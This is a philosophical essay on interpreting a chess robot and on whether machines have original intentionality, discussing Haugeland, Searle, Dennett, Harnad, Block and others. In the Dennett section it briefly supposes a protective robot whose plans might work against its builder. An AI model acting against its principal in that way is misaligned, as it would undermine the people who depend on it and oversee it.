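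Dretske's sense of "digital" differs from the usual one. A camera's file consists entirely of ones and zeros, but in his sense it still carries the information about the knight in analog form. Haugeland uses the word in another way, for games that are self-contained, definite and checkable. Chess is digital in Haugeland's sense even when the players use carved pieces and write nothing down.

If a robot kept every detail of its images, slight changes in the light would almost always stop it from recognising a position it had seen before, and it couldn't apply what it had learned in one game to another. The interpreter's sentence describes what the robot has recognised well because it omits these differences, but it describes poorly what the arm uses. A chess robot can use the same image to send a list of pieces to its chess program and a measurement of the knight's position to its arm, and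 the sentence covers only the list.

### Skills, moods and understanding

Descriptions of action leave things out too. Haugeland's 1978 article ended with arguments for and against cognitivism, which explains intelligent behaviour by rational thought. He raised difficulties about skills, moods and understanding. McCarthy's reply, *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"*, offers tentative answers.

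A good typist acts quickly and flexibly without seeming to reason. A cognitivist can say that the typist still reasons, but unconsciously and very fast. Haugeland thought other mechanisms were possible, and used holograms to illustrate this. With suitable optics, a hologram can turn an image of a page into a pattern with a bright spot wherever a certain letter occurs. It finds every occurrence at once through the way light waves add together, without making any inferences.

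McCarthy could accept this example because he thought an output could be related to its input as if by deduction, without claiming that the mechanism deduces. The bright spots are correct answers to the question of where the letter occurs, whatever produced them. The interpreter's descriptions can therefore be correct, but they don't explain how the typist does it.

McCarthy thought moods posed the hardest difficulty. A gloomy chess player may defend a position in which she would attack on a better day. McCarthy imagined that a melancholy mood is just a high level of a chemical, "melancholine", in the blood, and asked how this could affect which long-term goals seem worth pursuing. In an earlier draft of the *Comments*, he agreed with Haugeland that being in a mood does not work like adding a sentence about how one feels to one's other beliefs and reasoning from it.

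His suggestion was that moods affect which facts a person takes into account. He had proposed a form of reasoning, circumscription, in which one presumes that the items one has listed are all there are. Suppose a player has listed one effect of a move:

A = {it wins a pawn}.

She presumes that there are no others and decides to play it. On a gloomier day, she also thinks of a danger:

B = {it wins a pawn, it exposes the king}.

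This time she decides against it. In ordinary logic, adding a fact can never cancel a conclusion, because whatever follows from a set of facts also follows from any larger set that contains it. Here a new fact can cancel a conclusion, because the player presumes each time that her list is complete. Melancholine could therefore change her decision by making dangers come to mind more readily, even if she already knew about the danger. McCarthy acknowledged that the system that retrieves the facts would have to be partly non-logical, so her reasoning would only partly explain her decision.

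Some chess programs have a setting with a comparable effect, called contempt. It makes the program treat a draw as worse than it really is, so the program avoids safe exchanges and takes more risks. Suppose an engineer sets it high on Monday and low on Tuesday. The interpreter's transcripts may then show different moves in the same position. If both moves make sense, her scheme passes its test, but nothing in the transcripts explains why the robot was bold on Monday. If she added "the robot feels bold today", the sentence would describe how the robot gets from what it sees to what it does, rather than either of those things.

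McCarthy conjectures that a person can either manipulate symbols by learned rules or translate them into an "internal language", where she can combine them freely with other information. This is very like Evans's requirement for having a concept. Someone who only manipulates the symbols will miss conclusions that seem obvious to a person who understands them. An interpreter can look for this symptom in a robot. If a knight is on f3, the robot should know which squares the knight attacks and how high to lift another piece over it. A robot that plays excellent chess but keeps knocking over the knight has not combined the two kinds of information.

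Haugeland was also concerned with a more ambitious kind of understanding, in which people arrive at new standards of what makes sense, as the founders of modern physics did. It is hard to see how they could have got there just by reasoning well according to the old standards. In a milder example from chess, human grandmasters began to push the pawn at the edge of the board far forward more often after the program AlphaZero won games that way. The results of the games showed that the idea was good. An interpreter who finds a kitchen robot's action senseless may have no comparable way to discover that her own standards are at fault.

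### "Do that again"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already drawn a distinction close to McCarthy's in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that science may require us to describe a skilled performance by rules, but that the rules need not be involved in producing it. McCarthy thought this made it safe to describe skills in cognitive terms, while Dreyfus thought it showed what was wrong with trying to produce a skill by programming the rules into a machine.

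Dreyfus describes how a person could learn to reach for things without using geometry. The person waves her hand about at random, happens to touch something, and finds that this satisfies a need. She then repeats whatever she did, this time in order to touch the thing. The only principle she needs is "Do that again." Like "that shade", this instruction depends on something she already has, and a written description of the movement would be no use to her.

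He also distinguishes the space that a scientist measures from the space in which we reach. Two points may be close together on a ruler but far apart for an arm, which is why scratching one's back is not a slight extension of scratching one's ear. The same can be true for a robot. Suppose its arm is on a base that can turn either way but can't pass through the direction straight behind it. Two pieces stand 30 cm behind the base and 4 cm apart, one on each side of that direction. The arm has to swing about 352 degrees to get from one to the other, even though they are only about 8 degrees apart as seen from the base and the interpreter's descriptions of reaching for them might differ by a single word.

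In 1972 programmers still could not handle these discontinuities. Dreyfus repeats a rumour that nobody had yet programmed an elaborate mechanical arm Marvin Minsky had built by 1965. He was pessimistic about robots playing table tennis, since they would have to finish every calculation before the ball arrived. Industrial arms now make such calculations routinely, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people. He was also pessimistic about speech recognition, which is now an ordinary feature of phones. His view of how skills arise has held up better than his predictions. The table tennis robot learned its strokes largely by practising in simulation, which is closer to "do that again" than to following rules written by a programmer.

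His examples of perception create a further problem for the interpreter. He says that someone who expects water but drinks milk tastes neither at first, and recognises the milk only after hitting on the right expectation. The same haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Perception therefore depends on expectation, so an interpreter who always describes the same type of episode in the same way will sometimes be wrong.

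She can allow for this by making the description of an episode depend on what came before it, provided that she fixes the rule for doing so in advance. Dreyfus would object that human expectations are too indefinite for any such rule, because someone puzzled by a mouthful of milk does not go through a list of drinks. He may be right about how people recognise milk, but the interpreter only has to describe what the drinker finally takes it to be, and "milk" is a good description of that.

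### From "knight to f3" to a movement

Intentions that people can state in words must somehow lead to movements that they cannot describe that way. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia examine this step in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014) and argue that the motor representations that control a movement also represent its outcome, as an intention does, and not just a sequence of muscle contractions. Some of the evidence comes from monkeys that learned to pick up food with ordinary pliers and with pliers that closed when the hand opened. Many cells in the monkeys' motor cortex fired when the tips closed on the food, whether the hand was opening or closing.

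If an intention and a motor representation both represent outcomes, those outcomes need to match. Someone who intends to lift a cup while her motor system prepares to push it is likely to spill something. But the two have different formats, like a list of street names and a line on a map. The list and the line may give the same route, but checking this requires a way to relate one to the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an intention can include a demonstrative, so that a person intends to do *that*, and a motor representation determines which action "that" refers to.

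A robot without words can have something similar. Its program might contain the instruction "run routine 12", where routine 12 closes the gripper on a piece. The number refers to the routine without describing the movement, and the program can use it in plans. However, the number helps only if it is already linked to the right routine. Likewise, the demonstrative relies on a suitable motor representation and doesn't explain how the person came to have it ready. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie (2017) try to explain this with motor schemas, which are stored patterns for kinds of action, with details left open for perception to fill in. Engineers do much the same when they write a gripping routine with blanks for the object's position and width.

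The link can fail even when the decision and the movement are both faultless. Suppose the chess program locates the pieces relative to the edges of the board, but the arm goes to fixed points on the table. Someone pushes the board one square's width to the robot's right. The program rightly decides to move the knight from g1 to f3. The arm goes smoothly to where g1 used to be, picks up the bishop from f1, which is now there, and puts it on e3. If the next few moves are also off by one file, the interpreter can work out what happened. A single transcript entry would mislead, because the robot neither moved its knight to f3 nor intended to put its bishop on e3.

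As Foxall and Pinheiro (2022) explain in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, Bence Nanay thinks that most actions don't need beliefs and desires to guide them, and that perceptual states usually guide them instead. To grasp a cup, for example, a person must represent its weight, shape and distance. Nanay calls the states that represent these properties pragmatic representations. They are not propositional, but they can be correct or incorrect, depending on how well they guide the action.

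Foxall and Pinheiro ask how anyone could find out what such a state represents. People can put their beliefs into words, but these states are not beliefs. If a psychologist infers their content from behaviour instead, she seems to be using the behaviour to explain itself. The chess robot suggests an answer. An interpreter can watch ten grips, work out how one of the robot's internal signals varies with the knight's position, and use the signal to predict where the jaws will close on the eleventh. Her prediction may fail, so she is doing more than redescribing what she has seen.

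Successful grips don't always show that the robot has the position right, because, as Foxall and Pinheiro point out, a false perception can be useful by accident. Suppose the robot's camera reports every piece 3 mm too far to the right, and its bent arm always lands 3 mm to the left of where the program sends it. If a piece is at x, the arm arrives at

(x + 3) − 3 = x,

and every grip succeeds. One could say that the camera is wrong and the arm compensates, or that in this robot a signal of x + 3 means x. The two descriptions predict the same grips until a mechanic fits a straight arm. After that the robot always misses by 3 mm, although its camera works exactly as before.

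### Mind, body and surroundings

Haugeland thought that people depend on their particular bodies much as this robot depends on its bent arm. His essay *Mind embodied and embedded* argues against Descartes's idea that the mind could be just as it is if nothing else existed. He suggests that the signals from a person's brain to her fingers may suit only those fingers, so that even if a surgeon perfectly connected her nerves to someone else's hand, she couldn't tie her shoes with it. If so, her nerves would carry no general instruction that meant "cross the laces", only a pattern of activity that had this effect in her body.

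He also discusses Herbert Simon's example of an ant that takes a winding path across a beach. Simon argued that the path is complicated because the beach is, while the ant itself may be quite simple. In a passage from *from Having Thought* (2008), a selection of quotations from Haugeland's book, he replies that if the close interaction between the ant and the details of the surface determines the path, we must treat ant and beach as a unit to understand the path. He similarly claims that nerves carry so much, with so little simple structure, that they don't mark a boundary between two relatively independent parts.

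A good test of whether two parts are separate is whether one can be replaced without changing the other. The amount of information that passes between them can't settle the question. At 30 images a second, the robot's camera sends about 221 million bits a second through a cable, yet anyone can unplug the camera and attach another of the same model. The chess program passes the test. It has to send only log₂ 4,032 ≈ 12 bits to specify a move by its starting and destination squares, and it could send the same bits to a different arm or to a person who moved the pieces for it. The bent arm fails the test because, if it is replaced with a straight one, the robot can't grip anything until someone corrects the camera.

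This helps explain why the interpreter's sentences fit some parts of the robot's behaviour better than others. "Knight to f3" closely matches what the program sends to the arm, but no short sentence matches what passes between the camera and the motors while the jaws are closing. In a robot that runs on a single neural network, from image to motor commands, there may be no point at which 12 bits would be enough to carry the information being passed along.

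### Incomplete, or the wrong kind of explanation?

This could mean that sentence-like descriptions are incomplete, or that they are the wrong kind of explanation. A railway map that omits the hills is incomplete, but it still explains why a passenger has to change trains. Explaining thunder by the anger of the sky is the wrong kind of explanation, and more detail about the anger would not help.

The calculation with bits supports only the milder conclusion. A fuller account also isn't always a better one. McCarthy remarks in his draft that one can represent numbers by strings of beads, but that someone who knows all about beads may still be puzzled by Fermat's last theorem. Similarly, an engineer could have a complete record of the currents in the robot's motors and still not know why the robot moved the knight to f3.

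Haugeland favoured the stronger conclusion, at least about people. In *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, he rejects the assumptions that the world consists entirely of facts and that the mind is nothing more than the rational intellect. The interpreter's method comes close to making both assumptions, since her transcript is a list of facts and her test is whether the outputs are reasonable. This does little harm in chess, where a position is a short list of facts and the aim is fixed. The method is more doubtful when applied to a nurse who notices that a patient is frightened, or a cook who stops stirring when the sauce feels right.

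For some skills, one can test the stronger conclusion by looking for a better explanation. Imagine a cart that balances an upright pole by moving left and right. The sentence "The pole tips to the left, so the cart moves left to catch it" is true and makes sense every time. But suppose the force on the cart is always

F = aθ + bω,

where θ is the angle of the pole, ω is how fast the angle is changing, and a and b are fixed numbers. The formula covers everything the cart does, and more exactly than the sentence. By Bennett's standard, on which a single mechanical generalization makes talk of goals unnecessary, the sentence is the wrong kind of explanation.

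The same may be true of the gripper. If the jaws always close around the measured position of the piece, a one-line rule covers every grip, and saying that the robot noticed the 3 mm and decided to allow for it adds little. No such rule covers the choice of knight to f3, so the sentence about that choice is a suitable kind of explanation, though an incomplete one.

Dreyfus could fairly object that people's skills don't divide neatly into choosing and moving, since a table tennis player often decides where to aim during the stroke. A chess robot's choices can also depend on its grip. Suppose its knight and its rook can both take the queen with equal advantage, but the knight is leaning against a bishop and the robot's jaws won't fit between them. If the robot uses the rook whenever it can't grip the knight, and the knight otherwise, the lack of space between the pieces is part of its reason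 for the move. The interpreter should then add to her transcript that the knight was too close to the bishop to pick up.

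## Does a successful interpretation show that the robot itself means anything?

A newspaper's chess column passes the interpreter's test. Its moves are legal, most of them have a point, and anyone who reads "Nf3" as a knight's move to f3 can make sense of what follows. But nobody believes the newspaper is thinking about a knight. The marks are about a knight because chess players use them that way. If a chess robot's transcripts are equally sensible, we can't tell from them alone whether the robot means something by its moves, as a chess player does, or whether their meaning comes only from the people who read them, as it does with the newspaper.

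Haugeland described this difference as one between derived and original intentionality. A thing has derived intentionality if it gets its meaning from something else that already has meaning, as a written sentence does from the people who use it. It has original intentionality if it means something without getting its meaning in this way. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for readers to use. If someone puts the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may think a person is replying, but the computer is still a tool. A chess computer has the goal of beating its opponent, but its makers gave it that goal, so one can say that its intentionality is derived too.

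Dennett and Haugeland say that this line of thought persuades many people but isn't really an argument. It relies on the fact that people made the machine, but doesn't explain why something people made could not mean things in its own right.

The silent robot differs from the encyclopedia because the sentences in the transcript, which have derived intentionality, belong to the interpreter, and the robot never uses them. When the arm carries a knight to f3, the movement is itself the chess move, whereas the notation "Nf3" stands for it. It remains open whether the states that guide the arm are about the knight and, if so, whether that meaning comes from someone else.

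### A man inside the robot

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese characters by shape. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to choose which ones to hand back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions as well as a native speaker would, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

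One response is the robot reply. Its defenders accept that the computer understands nothing, but they attribute this to its isolation from the world. In the room, the character for "hamburger" is connected only to other characters. Suppose engineers put the computer in a robot with a television camera and motors, so that it does something very like perceiving and moving about. The character might now appear when a hamburger is in view and help guide the hand that picks it up. Defenders of the reply hold that this robot would genuinely understand.

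A camera also helped an interpreter decide whether a computer's punched cards referred to chess pieces or to bombs. The robot reply makes the stronger claim that the camera and motors give the symbols meaning for the robot itself.

Searle answers by imagining himself in the room, now inside the robot, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out work the motors, but he doesn't know this. In a chess version, he receives a card, finds its shape in the rule book and hands out another card, and the arm takes Black's queen. He doesn't know that there is a queen, a board or an arm, and as far as he can tell, the camera has only supplied more symbols.

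The man's ignorance of Chinese may not show that the whole system lacks understanding. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland says that Searle is playing the part of the processor, and that nobody suggested the processor would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system would. Searle had already replied to this objection when he first presented the case. He argued that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

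That answer is harder to apply to the robot, because a man can't memorise a camera and an arm. He could wear them and hear the camera's signals read out as numbers through an earphone, but he presumably still wouldn't see a queen. Even so, some philosophers would say that running the program had created a second mind, and that his ignorance isn't evidence about what that mind understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a point from David Cole that supports this view. If someone outside asks in Chinese what the answerer had for breakfast, the answer won't describe Searle's breakfast. This suggests that Searle isn't the one who means those answers, but it doesn't show that anyone does.

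Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that a program isn't enough, but thought that the right causal links between symbols and things might be. A man reading cards inside a robot provides one kind of link, and its failure doesn't show that every other kind would fail. This criticism is fair, but Fodor still has to say which links are right. The black queen and the light entering the lens both cause a symbol to appear, so he has to explain why the symbol would mean one rather than the other. Davidson raised the same difficulty about a lone creature's response to a tree.

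### Reading back one's own meanings

The meaning may also come from the interpreter. *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (Harnad, 1990) compares such an interpreter to someone who finds a message in tea leaves and, when asked to justify the reading, reads out more of the message. This mistake is easier to make with computer programs, because their symbols do have a consistent reading. Harnad treats having such a reading as part of the definition of a symbol system, so it can't be evidence that the system has a mind. For example, an interpreter can read the symbols in a simulated aeroplane as its height and speed even though the simulation doesn't fly.

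A simulated game of chess is still a game of chess, because the rules don't depend on what the pieces are made of. Chess therefore doesn't fit well with the comparison to simulated flight, which takes nobody anywhere. Harnad's point does apply to the robot's arm, because a simulated arm can't lift a physical chess piece.

The interpreter of a silent robot is partly protected against reading her own meanings into its behavior, because she fixes her scheme in advance, her descriptions must be true of the board, and the robot can fail the test. Harnad would still say that a scheme can fit perfectly without being correct, since he counts it as correct only if the robot really has a mind.

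He therefore asks for the symbols to be grounded. The robot must itself be able to pick out, sort, handle, name and describe the things its symbols refer to, working from its sensor input. A list matching symbols to objects isn't enough if someone else has to supply and interpret it.

By this standard, the letter N in Gambit's record of a game is poorly grounded, because Gambit can't tell a knight from a bishop by looking. If someone swaps the knights and bishops when setting up the board, Gambit will write N for the bishops. A robot that also compares the pieces' shapes with its record has a better-grounded symbol for knights, although it can do much less with knights than a person can.

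Harnad's full test requires a robot to be indistinguishable from a person both in conversation and in dealing with real objects. A chess robot would fail, but so would a dog. It therefore seems better to treat passing the test as excellent evidence of a mind than as a requirement for meaning anything. Harnad doesn't think that passing would guarantee a mind, and he says the same even of a duplicate that matched a person down to the neurons and molecules.

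### Raising an arm

Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some of a robot's intentions are more than an interpreter's projection. According to Searle, a person's arm may simply go up, but the person raises it only if their intention causes the movement. Hauser finds much the same difference in a robot. A technician may lift its arm to check the alignment, a short circuit may jerk the arm upwards, or the robot may raise it to flip a switch. The robot raises its arm in the ordinary sense only in the last case. So either the robot has intentions, or something other than intention distinguishes raising an arm from the arm simply going up.

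Hauser admits that the second option is possible, since the wind can uproot a tree without intending to. He therefore also considers the descriptions under which machines act. His computer initialises a printer to its east by sending electric signals east. If he moves the printer to the west, the computer still initialises it, so "initialising the printer" describes its aim better than "sending signals east". The interpreter used the same kind of test to rule out the idea that the chess robot was trying to move wood.

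The result depends on which program the computer is running, not on who is watching. Hauser concludes that when we say a machine is aiming at something, we may mean it as literally as we do of a person. He makes a good case that the difference is in the machine, but a programmer put the program there, so the aim might still be derived. Searle could also accept all of Hauser's differences and say that they distinguish between ways of behaving *as if* one had an aim.

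### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett rejects the idea that people have a special kind of meaning that machines lack. His main example, in a version of the Dennett and Haugeland essay, is a drinks machine built in the United States with a device for accepting quarters. A quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, which we can read as "this is a US quarter". A slug, a worthless piece of metal with similar physical properties, puts it into the same state. This is a mistake only because the people who built and use the device want it to accept quarters.

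Suppose a drinks company installs the device in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 look different from US quarters, but standard vending machines can't tell them apart, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device goes into the same state for all three objects in the table, but different cases now count as mistakes.

| Object accepted | In the United States | In Panama |
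|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett agrees with Ruth Millikan that when the meaning changes depends on what somebody selected the device to do. If the company chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one. If it came to Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once people start using it for the local coins.

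Searle and Fodor can accept all this, because they think the device has only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose a man named Jones travels from Earth to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses but belong to a different species. When he sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks we should interpret Jones by the same rules we use for the coin device, and that there is no deeper fact about what he believes. In his view, a shopping list that someone remembers has no more original intentionality than one on paper.

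To many people this seems wrong, because nobody assigned our memories their meanings. To make his view more plausible, Dennett imagines someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and hibernates inside a robot he has built to protect him until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, so it must make plans that he never considered, some of which may even work against him. Dennett argues that if we say the robot has only derived intentionality, because its builder designed it to serve his interests, we should say the same about ourselves, since natural selection in effect designed us to preserve our genes.

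This doesn't follow if derived intentionality has to come from something that already has intentionality. As Dennett says, natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. If it produced our intentionality, it produced meaning where there had been none, so ours is original. The evolutionary story may still show that a designer matters less than it seems to. If a process without purposes can produce creatures whose meanings are their own, it is not obvious why an engineer could not.

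The coin device is also unusually easy to reinterpret, because all it does with coins is accept or reject them. The chess robot would still be playing chess if it were moved to Panama. To interpret its states as being about something other than chess, one would have to find something else that matched all its captures, defences and threats, even though its camera and arm would still be dealing with chess pieces.

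### A regularity that nobody could see

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, tells a fable about two boxes connected by a copper wire. Scientists can explain every event in the boxes but can't explain a simple pattern. Button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and button *b* makes a green light flash. A third light, which is amber, never seems to flash. The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a string of 10,000 ones and zeros, different every time. When they alter a string before it reaches the second box, the amber light nearly always comes on.

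The scientists open the boxes, find two ordinary computers with enormous programs, and trace every step from the button to the light. They still can't work out what the strings that cause red flashes have in common. They also can't test every possible string, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts about the world. Button *a* makes Al's computer send a statement that is true according to its store of facts, written in English and coded as ones and zeros. Bo's computer translates the statement, checks it against its own store, and flashes red if it is true there too. Button *b* sends a false statement, which produces a green flash. A string that isn't a proper English sentence produces an amber one. Anyone who knows this can make the red light flash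 by sending the code for "Whales don't fly".

Dennett accepts that a description using only ones and zeros would pick out the same strings, but says it would be hopelessly complicated. Describing the robot's captures by its arm movements would be similarly complicated, since the movements have little in common except what they achieve. "It takes the undefended queen" describes a pattern that existed before anyone interpreted the robot.

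None of this shows that the boxes have original intentionality, since Al and Bo supplied the boxes' facts. Some philosophers in the fable say that the two men were in an important sense inside the boxes. Dennett asks why it would matter if they really had been inside, sending and judging the sentences themselves, since their brains are physical mechanisms too. One answer is that Al knows a whale when he sees one, whereas his computer has only sentences about whales. This is Harnad's complaint about grounding, and it is a good objection to the boxes but a weaker one to a robot that can find a knight and pick it up.

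### The machine with all the answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that would give sensible answers in any conversation of a certain length but has "the intelligence of a toaster". People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. Any clever pun it prints is one that a programmer thought of.

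Block extends this to robots. A camera image can be a grid of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such grids, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. If its other senses were similarly limited, a robot could in principle have a table giving a sensible movement for every sequence of inputs. The two-cup robot with a table of correct cups was a very small version of this.

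Good behaviour can mislead us about whose intelligence we are seeing. Block gives the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. An interpreter who watched only one board would think he was a brilliant player, which is the same kind of mistake as crediting the Mechanical Turk with its hidden player's moves.

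Block argues that a programmed machine can have intelligence of its own, rather than merely display its programmers' intelligence, if they build in general ways to learn and solve problems. Our intelligence is likewise our own even if our parents did a lot to produce it. Nor does he think a machine has to think as people do, since Martians might process information quite differently and still be intelligent. His argument requires only that looking up stored replies doesn't count as thinking, which is hard to deny.

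The enormous size of the table limits the practical importance of this example. With Haugeland's average of about 32 options per turn, a chess table with one reply to every possible sequence of forty moves by the opponent would have about

31.6⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰

entries, ten billion times as many as there are atoms in the Earth. A table organised by position could be much smaller, but there are still roughly 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. If the robot plays well in many unusual positions that the interpreter has just invented, she can be confident that it isn't using a complete table.

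This rules out one mechanism but doesn't show which one the robot uses. Block's conclusion also doesn't require anyone to build the machine. If a system could always behave sensibly without thinking, thinking can't just be the ability to behave sensibly. So even if the robot's transcripts are perfect, an interpreter who wants to know whether it thinks has a reason to look inside it.

### Hollow shells and poor substitutes

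In 1981, Haugeland divided critics of machine understanding into two groups. Some say that a machine would be a hollow shell, lacking something essential however well it performed. Others say that it would be a poor substitute, because it will never perform that well. He compared them to people who object to wine made from coal tar, either because it wouldn't be wine whatever it tasted like or because nobody can make it taste like wine. Searle and Block raise hollow-shell objections, while Dreyfus's doubts about programming skills into robots are mostly poor-substitute objections.

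Haugeland considers three things that the hollow shell might lack: consciousness, original intentionality and caring. He says we know too little about consciousness to be sure either that understanding requires it or that a machine couldn't have it. Original intentionality presumably depends on how a thing is built and disposed to behave. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them in response to evidence, whereas a book does nothing to support the sentences printed in it. And if a robot seemed disappointed, embarrassed, affectionate and hurt at the right times, it would be hard to insist that it cared about nothing.

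These replies require the critic to explain how we could tell that the ingredient was missing, but they don't prove that the robot would have it. Block can explain this for his table by pointing to how the machine produces its answers, but it is harder for someone who says only that the robot isn't conscious.

Haugeland thought the poor-substitute objection more likely to succeed. In the 2006 interview, he illustrated it with "The box was in the pen", a sentence Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used in 1960. A translator has to realise that a box is more likely to fit in a child's playpen than in a fountain pen. Haugeland called the results of decades of work on such problems "dismal". Today's language models usually handle such sentences easily, so this example no longer supports his view, although they learn from huge amounts of text rather than following the hand-written rules he was criticising.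 He thought the failure to deal with perception and skilled action was more revealing, and the evidence there still partly supports him. For example, Kripner and Straka's arm couldn't reliably move even a lone king.

### Taking responsibility

Haugeland later held that human original intentionality depends on the ability to take responsibility. He told Pagondiotis that nothing can be about the world unless it can be wrong about the world, and that whether it is wrong must depend on the things it is about. Scientists accept theories that rule out some experimental results, then run experiments that might produce those results. Someone who didn't care when theory and experiment conflicted couldn't be a scientist.

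He distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. The ordinary kind is trying to resolve such conflicts, perhaps by repeating a measurement or correcting a calculation. The deeper kind is needed when these efforts keep failing, and it means facing the possibility of having to give up the whole theory. He thinks human beings have their distinctive original intentionality only if some people are capable of this deeper responsibility at least sometimes.

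A chess robot that corrects an impossible position shows something like the ordinary kind of meaning. The deeper kind is harder to attribute to it. An engineer could make the robot stop playing after ten failed corrections, but the engineer, rather than the robot, would have decided when to give up.

Haugeland is confident that computers can't take responsibility, partly because a person can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. But if a system can understand Chinese when its processor doesn't, as he suggests in his reply to Searle, a robot might be able to refuse an order even though its processor can't refuse an instruction. People can refuse to do what they are told even though their neurons can't refuse to fire. To show that a robot can't take responsibility, Haugeland would need to find something missing from the robot as a whole.

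Dogs and most other animals would also fail to meet his standard, but he offers it only for the kind of original intentionality that seems to be unique to people. This leaves open whether a dog or a chess robot could have a simpler kind.

### Is anyone there?

A successful interpretation does not show whether a robot is conscious. The interpreter's scheme covers what reaches the camera and what the arm does, but not whether seeing the board feels like anything to the robot. The robot could pass her test with or without having any experiences.

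Harnad points out that nobody can be certain anyone else has a mind. But with other people we have more evidence than their behaviour. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain and body can come with experience, and other people have the same kind of brain and body. A robot may share some of our behaviour without having that kind of brain and body, so the same transcript is weaker evidence of consciousness in a robot than in a person.

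Researchers also disagree about whether a robot without consciousness could have intentions. Harnad thinks that only conscious minds have unconscious mental processes, so a robot without consciousness would have neither conscious nor unconscious intentions. Hauser thinks that a robot's actions give us a reason to attribute mental states to it, and that doubts about its consciousness aren't enough to override this reason. An interpreter can block the robot's route to test whether it will find another, which may be part of what "it intends to take the queen" means. This doesn't test whether trying feels like anything to the robot, if the sentence means that too.

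The same is true of pain. Suppose the robot pulls back its arm whenever it gets too close to a hot lamp. The interpreter can test "the robot avoids the lamp" by moving the lamp. If she says instead that the lamp hurts the robot, she could list other things a robot in pain would do, such as protecting the arm afterwards. But an engineer could build a robot to do everything on her list, and she still wouldn't know whether it felt pain.
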